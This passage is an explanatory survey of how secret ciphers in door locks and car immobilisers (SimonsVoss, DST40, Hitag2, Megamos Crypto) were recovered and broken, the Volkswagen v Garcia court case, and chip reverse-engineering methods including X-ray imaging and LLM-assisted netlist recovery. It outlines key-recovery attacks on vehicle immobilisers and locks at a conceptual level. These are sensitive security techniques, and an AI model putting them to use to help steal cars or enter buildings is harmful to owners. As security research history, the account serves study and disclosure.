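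DES should have hidden this weakness. The device calculates its response by applying the obscurity function twice, then using half of the result as a DES key to encrypt the other half. An eavesdropper who sees only the response would have to break DES before attacking the weaker function.

The lock also has to produce a new challenge each time. Good random numbers are difficult to generate on a small device, and SimonsVoss's programmers reused 40 bits of the DES key from the previous calculation in the challenge. These bits look random, but they are direct output of the obscurity function. The lock therefore sent part of the value that DES was meant to hide unencrypted.

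An attacker needed a valid transponder ID and a few unfinished exchanges with a lock, but no transponder. The lock derives the transponder's 128-bit key from a 64-bit number, which was the only remaining unknown, so the key was effectively 64 bits long. The lowest leaked bits depend on 30 of those 64 bits, and seven of the 30 enter only through XOR. The attacker can try all of the roughly eight million combinations of the other 23, solve simple equations for the seven, and then continue with the higher bits. With two leaked values, the calculation took over three minutes and left about 21 possible keys on average. With three, it took 11.5 seconds and left one key, and with five, it took 0.65 seconds.

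Either mistake would probably have been much less serious without the other. A well-designed function would have kept the key safe even with 40 bits of its output exposed, and without the leak an attacker would have had to attack DES as well. Driessen assumed that the results surprised both the manufacturer and its customers.

The system keys were a separate problem because every lock in an installation stored the same ones. Anyone who removed the electronics from one lock and read out its memory could imitate every transponder in the installation whose ID they knew. This took under 30 minutes, and the researchers found buildings where the electronics of the main entrance faced the street. Publishing the algorithm would not have made the attack easier or harder, since the weakness was in how the keys were stored.

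Nohl and colleagues wondered in 2010 why outsiders had not recovered more secret ciphers. Strobel and colleagues suggested that this was because the work takes a long time and requires people who can analyse hardware, software and ciphers.

SimonsVoss stayed in contact with the researchers and developed a patch that gave the lock a different source of random numbers. Customers could install it by radio or with a programming device, without replacing the locks. The researchers expected the patch to be available by the time their paper appeared, and the paper left out some constants and the changes to DES. The patch did not prevent anyone from reading the keys out of a lock's memory. SimonsVoss planned to address that by moving to hardware designed for security. Because the algorithm was in firmware, the researchers could read it once the protection failed, but SimonsVoss could also fix the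 worst flaw with an update. A cordless phone with DSC in its circuitry may need a new chip to run DSC2.

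## Car keys: three ciphers recovered without published chip images

An immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting unless the right chip, usually in the plastic head of the key, answers a radio challenge. A 1995 European directive made immobilisers compulsory in new cars, and several companies sold key chips with secret ciphers. The best-known ciphers are DST40 from Texas Instruments, Hitag2 from NXP and Megamos Crypto from the Swiss firm EM Microelectronic.

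All three ciphers became public without anyone publishing images of the chips. Researchers filled in the missing details of DST40 from a rough diagram and the chip's responses, an anonymous author published Hitag2, and a group from Nijmegen and Birmingham found Megamos Crypto in the software of a key-programming tool. The toolmaker may have obtained Megamos Crypto by imaging a chip, and an English court had to consider how much that possibility mattered.

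### DST40: a faulty diagram and a programmable chip

Texas Instruments used DST40 in car keys and in SpeedPass, a keychain tag for paying at petrol stations. In *Security Analysis of a Cryptographically-Enabled RFID Device*, Bono, Green and colleagues (2005) started from a diagram that Ulrich Kaiser had shown in a presentation and in a paper written with Texas Instruments employees. The diagram showed the main parts of the cipher but not their detailed logic or how they were connected. Some of it was wrong, at least for the chips the team tested.

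The diagram showed the team what kind of machine to look for, and they filled its gaps and corrected its errors by experiment. The chip accepts a new key by radio, so they could choose both the key and the challenge and compare the responses. They knew of no earlier published case of black-box analysis recovering a modern cipher, and they warned that their techniques would not transfer easily to other designs.

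Once the cipher was known, the key was easy to find because it has only 40 bits, or about 1.1 trillion possible values. The reader sends a 40-bit challenge, and the chip returns 24 bits of the encrypted result. One recorded answer leaves about 2⁴⁰ ÷ 2²⁴ = 65,536 keys that fit, and a second rules out practically all the wrong ones. Sixteen FPGAs found a key in under an hour. To search every key in an hour, each FPGA must try about 19 million keys per second.

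The team bought petrol several times in one day with a simulated SpeedPass tag. They also started a 2005 Ford with a bare metal copy of its key while their equipment answered the immobiliser. ExxonMobil, which ran SpeedPass, could look for suspicious purchases on its network and disable a tag. A car, like a door with a Mifare Classic reader, has no central computer to consult. The attack left the car about as secure as one without an immobiliser, since a thief would still have had to get in and turn the ignition.

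Bono and colleagues proved that outsiders could recover the DST40 cipher, but they deliberately left out details that would have let readers rebuild it.

### Hitag2: an anonymous publication

NXP's predecessor, Philips, introduced Hitag2 in 1996. According to Verdult, Garcia and Balasch in *Gone in 360 Seconds*, it became the most widely used immobiliser chip, fitted in more than 200 car models from at least 34 makes. Its cipher, a relative of Crypto-1, also has a 48-bit key and a 48-bit register. NXP advertised the chip's "unbreakable security levels".

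The design became public in 2007. In 2008, Nohl and colleagues listed it among the ciphers read from software, which is the usual explanation. Verdult and colleagues wrote only that someone had reverse engineered it. Without an account from the anonymous author, nobody can rule out a chip as the source, but there is no evidence that it was one.

Attacks became faster after publication. An early practical one took two days of computing, a later one took less than seven hours, and a cluster of FPGAs could try every key in under two hours. Verdult and colleagues reduced the time to less than six minutes on an ordinary laptop, including about a minute to collect data from the car. Their attack needed about 2³⁵ operations, roughly 1/8,000 of the number of possible keys.

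The researchers' attack relied on flaws in the cipher. Only 32 bits of its 48-bit state change unpredictably between sessions, so 16 bits of information about the key stay the same. A quarter of the time, the output also depends on only 34 of the 48 bits. Carmakers had added other faults, including default keys, predictable passwords and poor random number generators in the immobiliser units. In most of the cars the researchers tested from one French make, the secret key was not protected against reading, so a better cipher would not have helped.

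Nohl and colleagues gave the same origin for the remote-control cipher KeeLoq. AUT64, another car cipher, became public in 2018 after researchers analysed a widely used immobiliser system.

### Megamos Crypto: a cipher in a locksmith's tool

Police told researchers in the Netherlands that thieves were taking some cars in ways nobody could explain, and that the police suspected "car diagnostic" devices. This prompted Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015), in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, to examine the one major immobiliser chip that outsiders still knew little about. EM Microelectronic claimed to have sold more than 100 million immobiliser chips, including those with Megamos Crypto. Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo all used the cipher.

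Locksmiths and garages need to add new keys to cars, and they can program a Megamos key faster with a tool that can run the cipher. *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer* (Verdult and Garcia, 2015) names four such tools, none of which can recover the secret key from a key chip. The researchers bought one, the Tango Programmer, from the Bulgarian company Scorpio for €1,000.

Scorpio protected its program by running it on a custom virtual machine, whose instruction format ordinary disassemblers can't read, and by adding tricks to stop anyone from watching it run. The researchers observed how the contents of memory changed, guessed the intermediate calculations and automatically removed instructions that had no effect on the result, leaving only the cipher.

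The researchers promise the design "in full detail", but their paper leaves out the function that produces each output bit, so a reader cannot build a working copy from the paper alone. They also withheld their attack tools.

### A 96-bit key with 56 bits of strength

Megamos Crypto has a 96-bit key, twice as long as Hitag2's. Trying every key would be infeasible, but the cipher's registers are too small to use the key's full length.

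Suppose the toy cipher took an eight-bit key, loaded four of the bits into its register at the start, and XORed in the other four over the next four steps. There would be 256 possible keys, but the register could still hold only 16 combinations after the last key bit went in. An eavesdropper could test those 16 against the keystream and then run the cipher backwards to find the key.

Megamos Crypto has one 23-bit register, one 13-bit register and three 7-bit registers, for a total of 57 bits. The 13-bit register starts with only 12 variable bits, and no other register feeds into it, so an attacker faces 56 unknown bits. To start the cipher, the car and the key chip add 56 bits of the secret key to a nonce from the car. They feed in the remaining 40 bits of the secret key one at a time.

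An attacker who has recorded an exchange can start with all 2⁵⁶ states the cipher might be in after the last key bit. The last 15 bits of the key chip's answer depend only on this state and reduce the candidates to 2⁴¹. Each step backwards then adds an unknown key bit, which doubles the number of candidates, but 33 of the steps also have a recorded output bit, which halves it again. The seven earliest steps have no recorded output, so the number grows to 2⁴⁸. The attacker can calculate the other 56 key bits from each candidate, then use the 48 output bits of a second recording to identify the right key.

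Running this cipher backwards is harder than with Crypto-1 because some of its steps are nonlinear. About 19% of states have no possible predecessor, 62.5% have one, and about 19% have two. The average is one, so running the cipher backwards doesn't lengthen the list of states on average.

Verdult and colleagues put the work at 2⁵⁶ steps of the cipher, which they equate with 2⁴⁹ encryptions because each encryption takes many steps. They estimated from a simulated circuit that a machine with 120 FPGAs would finish in less than two days. They also designed a version that needs 2⁴⁹ lookups in a 12-terabyte table, but thought it would be difficult to run on ordinary hardware. Both versions take about 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion, times less work than the key length suggests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's DES machine could search 2⁵⁶ possibilities in 1998, only a few years after Megamos Crypto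 was designed.

The key chip also has no random number generator. Only the car supplies a nonce, so the chip always gives the same answer to the same message. An attacker can therefore approach the car and the key at different times, instead of having to record a complete exchange between them.

### Weak keys and open memory

Two attacks that needed much less computation depended on how carmakers had set up the chips. Many chips had memory that was unlocked or locked with a default PIN that anyone could look up, so a stranger could overwrite the secret key by radio. The chip stores the key in six blocks of 16 bits and accepts them one at a time, which let the researchers test parts of the key separately, in at most 3 × 2¹⁶ (about 197,000) attempts. They recovered keys from several cars this way, each within half an hour, and started the engines.

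A slower version of this attack takes about two and a half hours and relies only on whether the chip accepts or rejects each message. Someone who knew nothing about the cipher could have used it to recover a key, so keeping the algorithm secret did not protect these cars against this attack.

Many of the recovered keys also began with 32 zeros. Some carmakers apparently used only 64 of the 96 bits, probably so the chips would work with older systems. With a precomputed 1.5-terabyte table, a laptop could find a key with 32 known zeros in a few minutes. Another key had such a regular pattern that Verdult and colleagues estimated its real strength at 24 bits, or about 17 million possibilities.

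| Problem | Where it lies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 56-bit state behind a 96-bit key | Cipher | New chip |
| No random number from the key chip | Chip and protocol | New chip |
| Key written in 16-bit blocks | Chip | Lock the memory |
| Unlocked memory or default PIN | Carmaker's settings | Lock the memory and set a random PIN |
| Keys with 32 zeros | Carmaker's choice of keys | Random keys |

Owners with a suitable radio reader could lock the memory themselves. Fixing the cipher's weakness required a new chip, but that weakness also took the most effort to exploit.

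### Volkswagen goes to court

Thales, a French electronics group, designed the algorithm in the mid-1990s and licensed it to EM Microelectronic. EM sold its chips to Delphi, which supplied complete immobilisers to Volkswagen and other carmakers, as Communications of the ACM (2013) reported. The researchers told EM about the flaws in November 2012 and planned to publish in August 2013. They gave nine months' notice, longer than the six customary for hardware, but EM reacted slowly and Volkswagen did not learn of the paper until 23 May. Flavio Garcia, a co-author, had moved to the University of Birmingham in February, so Volkswagen could sue in England.

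On 25 June 2013, in *Volkswagen v. Garcia*, Mr Justice Birss of the High Court granted an interim injunction, an order that applies until a full trial. It required the researchers to remove the confidential parts of the paper, but they withdrew the whole paper instead. Roel Verdult still spoke at the conference that August, without discussing the flaw in the cipher. USENIX, which runs the conference, published the paper in August 2015.

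The weak keys and poor key updating were not at issue in the case, so the researchers could probably have published those findings in 2013, with advice on locking the memory. The injunction delayed publication of the cipher by two years, but the delay in publishing this advice was at least partly the researchers' choice.

### Why the source of the algorithm mattered

Volkswagen and Thales sued for breach of confidence, and an English precedent seemed to favour the researchers. Mars, a maker of coin mechanisms, had encrypted data in its machines so that only approved agents could adjust them for new coins. Its rival Teknowledge worked out the system from the product. According to a law report in The Independent, the court held in 1999 that decrypting information in a product on the open market was not a breach of confidence. The parties in the Volkswagen case argued on the assumption that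 this decision was correct.

On that assumption, a cipher's legal status depends on how someone obtained it. If Scorpio had bought a key chip, cut it open and read the gates under a microscope, a possibility the judgment discusses as "chip-slicing", the precedent would have covered its work. If Scorpio had instead received the algorithm from someone breaking a confidence, researchers who should have realised this could also be liable, even though they had bought the program honestly and reverse-engineered it themselves.

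Accounts of the judge's decision conflict. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* first says that he found the tool legitimate, then says that the claimants had successfully called its legitimacy into question. The legal blog post *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013) is more coherent. It says that the judge refused to treat Scorpio's Bulgarian address or the broken English on its website as proof of wrongdoing. But he found the program's origins "murky", thought the claimants would probably show at trial that it was not legitimate, and held that the researchers should have appreciated this.

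The blog's version also fits the outcome better, because the Mars precedent would have removed much of the basis for the injunction if the judge had accepted the tool as legitimate. But he was predicting the result of a trial and did not establish how Scorpio had obtained the cipher. Somebody may have read Megamos Crypto from a chip and never published the pictures.

The judge also weighed freedom of expression. English courts should be "exceedingly slow" to stop a publication before trial unless the claimant will probably win, and he thought Volkswagen or Thales probably would. He recognised the value of academic free speech but gave more weight to "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". He dismissed the researchers' appeal to responsible disclosure as self-justification. The Dutch court gave publication more weight when it ruled against NXP in 2008, but the researchers in that case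 had recovered the cipher from NXP's own products.

Robert Carolina, a lawyer, and Kenneth Paterson, a professor of information security, both at Royal Holloway, published a detailed critique of the judgment, which Communications of the ACM summarised. They were puzzled that the court had concluded so quickly that Scorpio had misappropriated a trade secret, since the judgment described little evidence for it. They also thought the judge had misunderstood responsible disclosure. Researchers following this practice tell the maker about a flaw and set a publication date at the same time, so that the maker has a reason to act. The court's definition left out the date, so the judge saw the researchers' refusal to move it as irresponsible.

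Carolina and Paterson's criticism of the evidence is convincing, but the question of timing is harder. A deadline is useful if the maker can act before it expires, and a carmaker cannot replace the chips in millions of keys within nine months. They noted that researchers may wait longer than six months when a flaw is serious and has no simple fix. But the two-year delay does not seem to have led to a fix for the cipher either. In 2015, Verdult and colleagues understood that measures had been taken against the attacks on weak keys and open memory, the two problems that the case was not about.

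Carolina and Paterson also expected the ruling to discourage security research in Britain and make foreign researchers wary of British partners. A 2026 paper by Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas is the first qualitative study of researchers' experiences of legal risk, according to *Above the Parapets*, a post on the disclose.io blog. The paper is about anti-hacking law, so it can support the general worry that legal risk discourages research, but not the prediction about this ruling.

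### A €50,000 chip and a €1,000 tool

The court heard that reverse engineering the chip itself would cost about €50,000, far more than the Mifare team's equipment cost but less than the University of Virginia's figure for professional work. This was an estimate for one chip, and no published project has tested it.

The figure is a poor measure of how well the secret was protected, because only the first person to read the chip has to pay it. Scorpio would need to sell 50 tools at €1,000 each to bring in €50,000. Anyone after the first person can work from a copy in software, without a laboratory. They still have to defeat the program's protection, which was difficult and took the researchers an unknown amount of time.

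Thales and EM also could not keep the cipher out of software simply by putting it in a chip. Drivers lose keys, and garages will pay for a tool that makes new ones without the carmaker's help, so toolmakers had a commercial reason to obtain the algorithm by any means and write their own version.

A paper with the complete cipher and its flaws would still have helped a skilled thief copy a key from a radio recording. The Tango Programmer could not do this, although it could add a new key to a car if the user had access to the car's internal network. However, the cipher attack required access to both the car and its key, as well as a specialised machine, and the less demanding attacks relied on bad settings. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, objected that the injunction would not stop criminals from doing what they already did. The legal blog's author replied that Volkswagen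 and Thales now knew of the weakness and could fix it, which was true for future cars but offered little to people who already owned an affected car.

Paying a laboratory the €50,000 to read a chip they had bought would also have put the researchers in a safer legal position, because they could have relied directly on the Mars precedent. Carolina and Paterson pointed out that lawful ways to publish the algorithm without the owners' permission were reasonably accessible. The injunction therefore protected a secret that anyone could probably have obtained and published lawfully for about €50,000.

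### Replacements

By 2015 carmakers could buy immobiliser chips that used AES, such as NXP's Hitag Pro and Atmel's ATA5795. Verdult and colleagues knew of only one company, Atmel, that had also published its protocol for others to examine. For years, NXP had encouraged carmakers to switch to a published cipher.

Verdult and Garcia wrote that a better chip would cost at most $1 more, and were surprised that makers of cars costing $50,000 or more hesitated to pay it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the industry, because small cars such as the Volkswagen Polo also used Megamos Crypto, and a new cipher requires changes to the immobiliser unit as well as the key. Bono and colleagues had warned ten years earlier that long production cycles could delay a new cipher by years, and that replacing existing keys would be expensive.

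Texas Instruments replaced DST40 with another secret cipher, DST80, which has an 80-bit key. Researchers published DST80 in 2020 in a study that included extracting firmware from immobiliser units.

Even AES does not stop a relay attack, in which thieves forward the radio signals between a car and its key elsewhere. The genuine key calculates the right answer, so the thieves don't have to break the cipher or know how it works. Researchers demonstrated this on cars with keyless entry in 2011. In 2015, The Independent's *Car-hacking scandal* reported that four in ten car thefts in London involved electronic hacking, but the figure does not separate thefts in which a cipher was broken from those in which thieves relayed a signal or programmed a new key.

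## Whether imaging still works on dense, large or disguised chips

The chips studied in the Mifare, Legic and SimonsVoss work were small, with at most about 10,000 gates, and an ordinary optical microscope could show their features. *HAWKEYE*, by Leander, Paar and colleagues, puts today's digital chips at a few hundred thousand gates or more, and those in phones and laptops at hundreds of millions.

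Plötz and Nohl wrote in their Legic paper that the effort grows with the size of the chip, and that recovering a whole microprocessor with millions of gates "seems impractical with the current tools". But they expected their techniques to work on smartcards and on trusted platform modules, the security chips in many computers. The encryption in such a chip is often a small, separate block, so an attacker can photograph that block alone. The best protections they knew were to mix the security circuits with the other circuits by routing the wires randomly, and to make the features too small for an optical microscope. Chipmakers have since shrunk their features for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

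### Too small for light

An optical microscope can't separate details much finer than half the wavelength of the light it uses, and visible light has wavelengths of about 400 to 700 nanometres (nm). Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation after a length, such as 130 nm or 7 nm. The name is only a rough guide to the size of the features, but a 130 nm chip does have details too fine for an optical microscope.

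Advanced chips also have far more to photograph. They hold more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, according to *New X-ray world record* (Senn, 2024), whereas the logic of the Mifare Classic had about 40,000 in total, at four transistors per gate. The Mifare chip had six layers, and a modern processor has more than 15 layers of wiring alone, according to *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022). The Mifare team's pixels were about 100 nm wide, so photographing their whole chip once would take about 600 million pixels. A chip of one square centimetre with 15 layers, photographed at 10 nm per pixel, would take 15 trillion.

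For details this small, analysts use a scanning electron microscope. Its electrons barely penetrate the surface, so analysts still have to remove the layers one by one. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers, describes a procedure much like the Mifare team's, but with far more expensive tools. Analysts often cut straight through one chip first to learn how thick each layer is and what it is made of. They strip the layers from another chip with acid, polishing or ion beams, and image metal with one kind of detector and transistor gates with another. Software, increasingly based on machine learning, then labels every wire, via and transistor.

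Preparation and imaging equipment can cost millions of dollars. Karadağ and colleagues write that imaging is used in practice mainly for national security and supply-chain work, and that the gap between academic research and current chips is widening.

That sounds gloomier than *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* (Azriel, Speith and colleagues, 2021), which called netlist extraction "rather well understood" and said that industry had established techniques for it. Christof Paar, a security researcher in Bochum, co-wrote both surveys and *HAWKEYE*, which says that the job takes skilled people weeks or months. The accounts are consistent if companies and state agencies can do work that universities mostly can't afford. However, outsiders have few ways to check how well the work goes. Only 30 of the 187 papers came with usable material such as software or images, and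 Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of seven.

### Comparing a chip with its design files

The best public test on fairly modern chips is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), in which Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues looked for hardware Trojans, malicious changes that a factory might secretly make to a design. They used four chips that Moos had designed, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm generations. They could not alter finished chips, so half the team altered the design files. The other half had to find every difference between the files and the silicon without knowing what to look for.

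The team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, which exposed the standard cells without removing the metal layers above. They took several thousand pictures with an electron microscope, and software compared the cells with the design one by one. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the team found 37 of 40 changes, including all those at 90, 65 and 40 nm, and missed three subtle ones at 28 nm. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. At 28 nm, a speck of dust could cover a whole row of cells.

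The pictures required an advanced laboratory, but ordinary computers were enough to analyse them, according to the team's talk, CCC's *Unlocking Hardware Security*.

The 93% measures how often the software noticed a difference from a known design, not how well it could recover a secret circuit. The team already knew which cell should be at each position. Someone with an unknown chip has to work out what each type of cell does and trace all the wires. The Bochum team did not need to trace the wires, so its test would have missed a change made only in the metal.

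Errors are also far less serious in a comparison, where a person can recheck 500 suspicious cells in a day or two. In an unknown design, nothing marks where the software went wrong. If it reads each connection correctly 99.99% of the time, it has about an 86% chance of reading a block of 1,500 connections without error, like the part of the Mifare chip that Nohl's team traced. In a circuit with a million connections, it would make about 100 errors.

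### X-rays instead of polishing

X-rays pass through a chip's layers, so they can show the wiring in three dimensions without anyone removing the layers. No X-ray lens can focus finely enough for modern chips, so researchers use a method called ptychography. They move the chip through the beam in small steps, so that each illuminated spot overlaps its neighbours, and record the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step. A computer then searches for the structure that best fits all the patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

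In 2017, a Swiss and American team used X-rays to image an Intel Pentium processor of the 22 nm generation, bought in a shop for about $50, without destroying it. *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits* (Holler, 2017) reported a resolution of 14.6 nm on chips of both known and unknown design. The wiring was clear, but the parts of individual transistors were still fairly blurry (IEEE Spectrum, *3D X-ray Tech for Easy Reverse Engineering of ICs*). In 2024, the method reached 4 nm on a commercial chip of the 7 nm generation. Collecting the data took 40 hours, but *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (Physics Today, 2024) says that a planned upgrade of the X-ray source could in theory cut this to an hour.

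The X-ray method was not fully non-destructive at first. For the 2017 image, the team cut a cylinder 10 micrometres wide out of the processor, because the X-rays could not get through much more material. They later found that tilting the chip in the beam let them image a region of a flat chip without cutting it out. As a test, they planted a small flaw in the design file of a 16 nm chip, and the mismatch between the file and the image was obvious.

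X-ray imaging is still very slow for anything larger than a small region. On the 16 nm chip, Levi and Aeppli report 30 hours for a square 0.3 millimetres wide at 500 nm resolution, and 60 hours for a region 40 micrometres wide at 19 nm. If that region was square, a square millimetre at the finer resolution would take more than four years and a square centimetre more than 400. They expect better sources and optics to eventually supply 10,000 times as many X-rays, which would cut the time for a square centimetre to about 16 days.

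Their article includes the line "No trade secret or hardware trojan can hide", which is close to Nohl's claim that nothing can be hidden in silicon. In USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024), Levi also said that, with a few upgrades, there was no real barrier to selling non-destructive reverse engineering as a service. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, including Levi, wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods lack the throughput for large-scale inspection. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, since Levi was describing a future service, but the later one is the better guide to what a laboratory can do with a whole chip today.

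These images came from synchrotrons, large facilities where few attackers could book time to recover a cipher. For older chips, laboratory equipment is catching up. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, used a modified electron microscope at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to make X-rays next to a thinned 130 nm chip. They imaged 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours for the same region with their previous detector. The 75 to 80 nm resolution was enough for the chip's 160 nm wires, but not for a modern processor. *BeST* (2026) applies a new reconstruction method to part of a commercial 40 nm microcontroller, but it also relies on a synchrotron.

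An attacker who wants a cipher gains little from keeping the chip intact, since a second one costs a few dollars. X-rays mainly help the attacker by avoiding the errors that uneven polishing and misaligned layers cause when a chip is ground down and photographed layer by layer. An inspector who wants to install the chip afterwards benefits much more from keeping it intact.

### How small the target is

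A secret cipher takes up very little of a large chip, and it gets smaller as transistors shrink. The smallest AES circuit of 2008 took 3,400 gate equivalents, or about 13,600 transistors. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, it would fit in a square less than 12 micrometres wide, and Crypto-1 would fit in a square 4 micrometres wide. Real layouts are less dense and many ciphers are larger, but even at a tenth of that density, the AES circuit would fit in the 40-micrometre region that the X-ray team scanned in 60 hours.

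The billions of other transistors therefore add less work than one would expect from their number, if the attacker knows where to look. But a coarse X-ray survey doesn't show individual gates, so if the designer has scattered the cipher among unrelated logic, the attacker has to image a large part of the chip at full resolution before starting to search for it.

Once there is a netlist, though, scattering a cipher's gates across the chip hardly hides it. Leander and colleagues built HAWKEYE to find ciphers by how their gates connect, regardless of where they sit. A cipher repeatedly computes its next state from its current one, as the toy register does when it computes each new bit from its own contents. HAWKEYE follows the connections and looks for groups of flip-flops with this kind of closed, local computation, which doesn't require prior knowledge of the algorithm.

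Researchers ran HAWKEYE on a netlist of OpenTitan's Earl Grey, an open-source security microcontroller with 424,341 gates. It found all the major ciphers and hash functions in 44.3 seconds. In smaller tests with ciphers embedded in other circuitry, it found the right registers in 35 of 36 cases. On six designs without any cryptography, it reported zero to three false candidates for each. But the researchers generated all these netlists from source code, so they contained no imaging errors. HAWKEYE is also not designed for ciphers protected against side-channel attacks (which extract keys from power use or timing), and many security chips have such protection.

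Some designs can be recovered without a microscope. An FPGA reads its circuit from a configuration file, and researchers can convert that file into a netlist once they understand its format. Makers encrypt these files, but attackers have repeatedly got around the encryption. Leander and colleagues mention Russia's R-187P1 Azart military radio, which contains an FPGA that supposedly runs secret ciphers.

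The researchers who exposed the TETRA ciphers had identified a chip they were confident contained the ciphers. They decided not to open it because reading software would take much less time and money, and they found a software version.

### From gates to a readable design

Nohl's team could analyze Crypto-1's 400 gates by hand. For larger circuits, *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) traces a shift from manual work to graph methods and machine learning. Language models have since taken over part of the work.

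*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) describes LOCA, a system that turns a netlist into RTL, the kind of code engineers use to design circuits. LOCA divides the netlist into pieces, each containing a group of related flip-flops and all the logic that determines their next values. In the toy register, such a piece would contain the four flip-flops and the XOR gate between a and d. An AI agent rewrites each piece as short code, and a separate program either proves that the code matches the gates or returns an input for which it doesn't. More agents then combine the pieces, with a proof at every step.

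A rewrite counted as a success if it was proved equivalent to the original and removed more than 60% of the basic logic operators. LOCA succeeded for 17 of 21 combinations of model and circuit, compared with six when the model got the whole netlist in one prompt. With the cheapest model, the median cost was below a dollar. The largest circuit on which the final version succeeded was a controller with 4,909 gates, in one of four runs. An earlier version managed a 20,794-gate subset of Intel's 80386 processor.

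LOCA failed in all three runs on the main comparison's only DES circuit, which has 3,375 gates. Its best proved version removed only 39% of the operators, perhaps because the cipher's substitution tables don't reduce to arithmetic. This would make a stolen cipher harder to understand and therefore to attack, but the netlist would still be enough to simulate and use it.

*RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handled larger circuits of a simpler kind. Its AI-guided system recovered all 30 netlists from a 2022 contest, with proofs, while two earlier tools had recovered 23 and 26. These circuits have no flip-flops, so the system could at most help with parts of a cipher, such as a filter function. Size is also a poor measure of difficulty here, since the largest circuit, with 91,584 gates, only adds up 13 products.

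| System | What it does | Largest circuit |
|---|---|---|
| HAWKEYE | Finds the ciphers in a netlist | 424,341 gates |
| RTLREX | Rewrites arithmetic without flip-flops as readable code | 91,584 gates |
| LOCA | Rewrites circuits with flip-flops as readable code | 4,909 gates (20,794 in an earlier version) |

None of these netlists came from photographs. If someone traces a wire wrongly, the code will reproduce the mistake, and a proof that the code matches the netlist won't reveal it. AI has made the last stage of the work much easier, but getting a correct netlist out of a modern chip is still laborious.

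### Gates that look alike

A designer can also lay out a chip so that even a clear photograph is misleading. Nohl and colleagues considered a mild version of this, a cell library with many different-looking variants of each gate, and said software could work out the variants' functions from their transistors. Circuit camouflage is harder to overcome. It uses cells that look the same under a microscope but compute different functions, for example because some contacts appear to connect two layers but don't.

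Suppose the analyst knows that a cell is a NAND, NOR or XNOR gate, but cannot tell which. NAND gives 0 only if both inputs are 1, NOR gives 1 only if both are 0, and XNOR gives 1 if the inputs are equal.

| Inputs | NAND | NOR | XNOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An analyst can tell whether a disguised gate is a NAND, NOR or XNOR using the inputs (0,1) and (1,1). If (0,1) gives 1, the gate is a NAND. If it gives 0, the analyst tries (1,1), and a 1 means XNOR while a 0 means NOR. The inputs (0,0) don't help, because all three gates output 1.

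In a real circuit, the analyst can't set a camouflaged gate's inputs directly, but may be able to set them by loading the register. If a camouflaged cell replaces the AND gate in the toy cipher's filter, d XOR (b AND c), loading the state 0010 sets d to 0 and gives the hidden gate the inputs 0 and 1, so the keystream bit is the gate's output. Loading 0110 does the same for the inputs 1 and 1, and the two outputs together are enough to tell which of the possible gates it is.

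Hidden gates can also feed each other. Suppose a first hidden gate takes x and y, and a second takes the first one's output and z. There are nine possible combinations of gate types. Setting x and y to 0 makes the first gate output 1 whatever its type, so the analyst can identify the second gate by setting z to 0 and, if necessary, to 1. Two more inputs then identify the first gate, so at most four tests are needed.

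For 64 hidden gates there are more than 10³⁰ combinations, too many for anyone to plan the tests by hand. Analysts use a SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a long list of logical conditions. The solver finds two combinations that both fit everything observed so far, and an input for which they would give different outputs. The analysts feed that input to a working chip, and the chip's output rules out at least one combination and usually a great many. They repeat this until no such input exists. Any remaining combinations behave identically, so it doesn't matter which of them the designer used.

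A designer can slow this down by choosing hidden functions that differ on very few inputs, so each test rules out few wrong guesses. But a wrong guess then gives the right output almost every time. This may protect a product against exact copying, but a cryptographer can still look for weaknesses using a version of the cipher that is wrong once in billions of inputs.

The method needs a correct netlist of everything that isn't hidden, a working chip, and a way to set the circuit's inputs and read its outputs. Most of those inputs and outputs are flip-flops deep inside the chip. Manufacturers usually build in a scan chain, a test circuit that links the flip-flops so the factory can load and read them. A maker of security chips can disable the scan chain after testing. The analyst then has to control the chip through its ordinary interface, which takes longer and may never bring some hidden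 gates into the required state.

Several of the earlier products already gave researchers much of this access. Firmware on the cordless phone chip could load and read the cipher's registers, the Texas Instruments car key accepted new keys by radio, and NXP sold readers that ran Crypto-1 on chosen inputs. Camouflaged gates would probably have only delayed the researchers.

### Hidden doping and locked circuits

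Doping, the addition of small amounts of other elements to silicon, determines how the silicon conducts. By changing the doping, a designer can make a transistor conduct always or never without altering the shape of any cell or wire. In a two-input NAND gate, two transistors in a row connect the output to 0 volts. If the transistor for the first input always conducts and the matching transistor on the supply side never does, the gate ignores the first input and inverts the second, but it still looks like a NAND gate in a photograph.

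The test above exposes the difference, because the input (0,1) gives 1 for a real NAND and 0 for the altered one, but the analyst has to suspect the gate first. With normal camouflage the analyst can see which cells are ambiguous, whereas altered doping could be in any cell, and treating every gate as unknown makes the solver's problem far larger. An electron microscope can be set up to reveal doping by showing differences in electrical charge, but this means extra work across the whole area.

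A saboteur can also disguise gates. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Hardware Trojans* (Paar, 2022) covers camouflaged gates together with Trojans, including one below the transistor level. Comparing cell shapes, as was done in Bochum, could miss such a Trojan. A buyer who accepts disguised gates to protect the maker's secrets therefore makes the chip harder to check for tampering.

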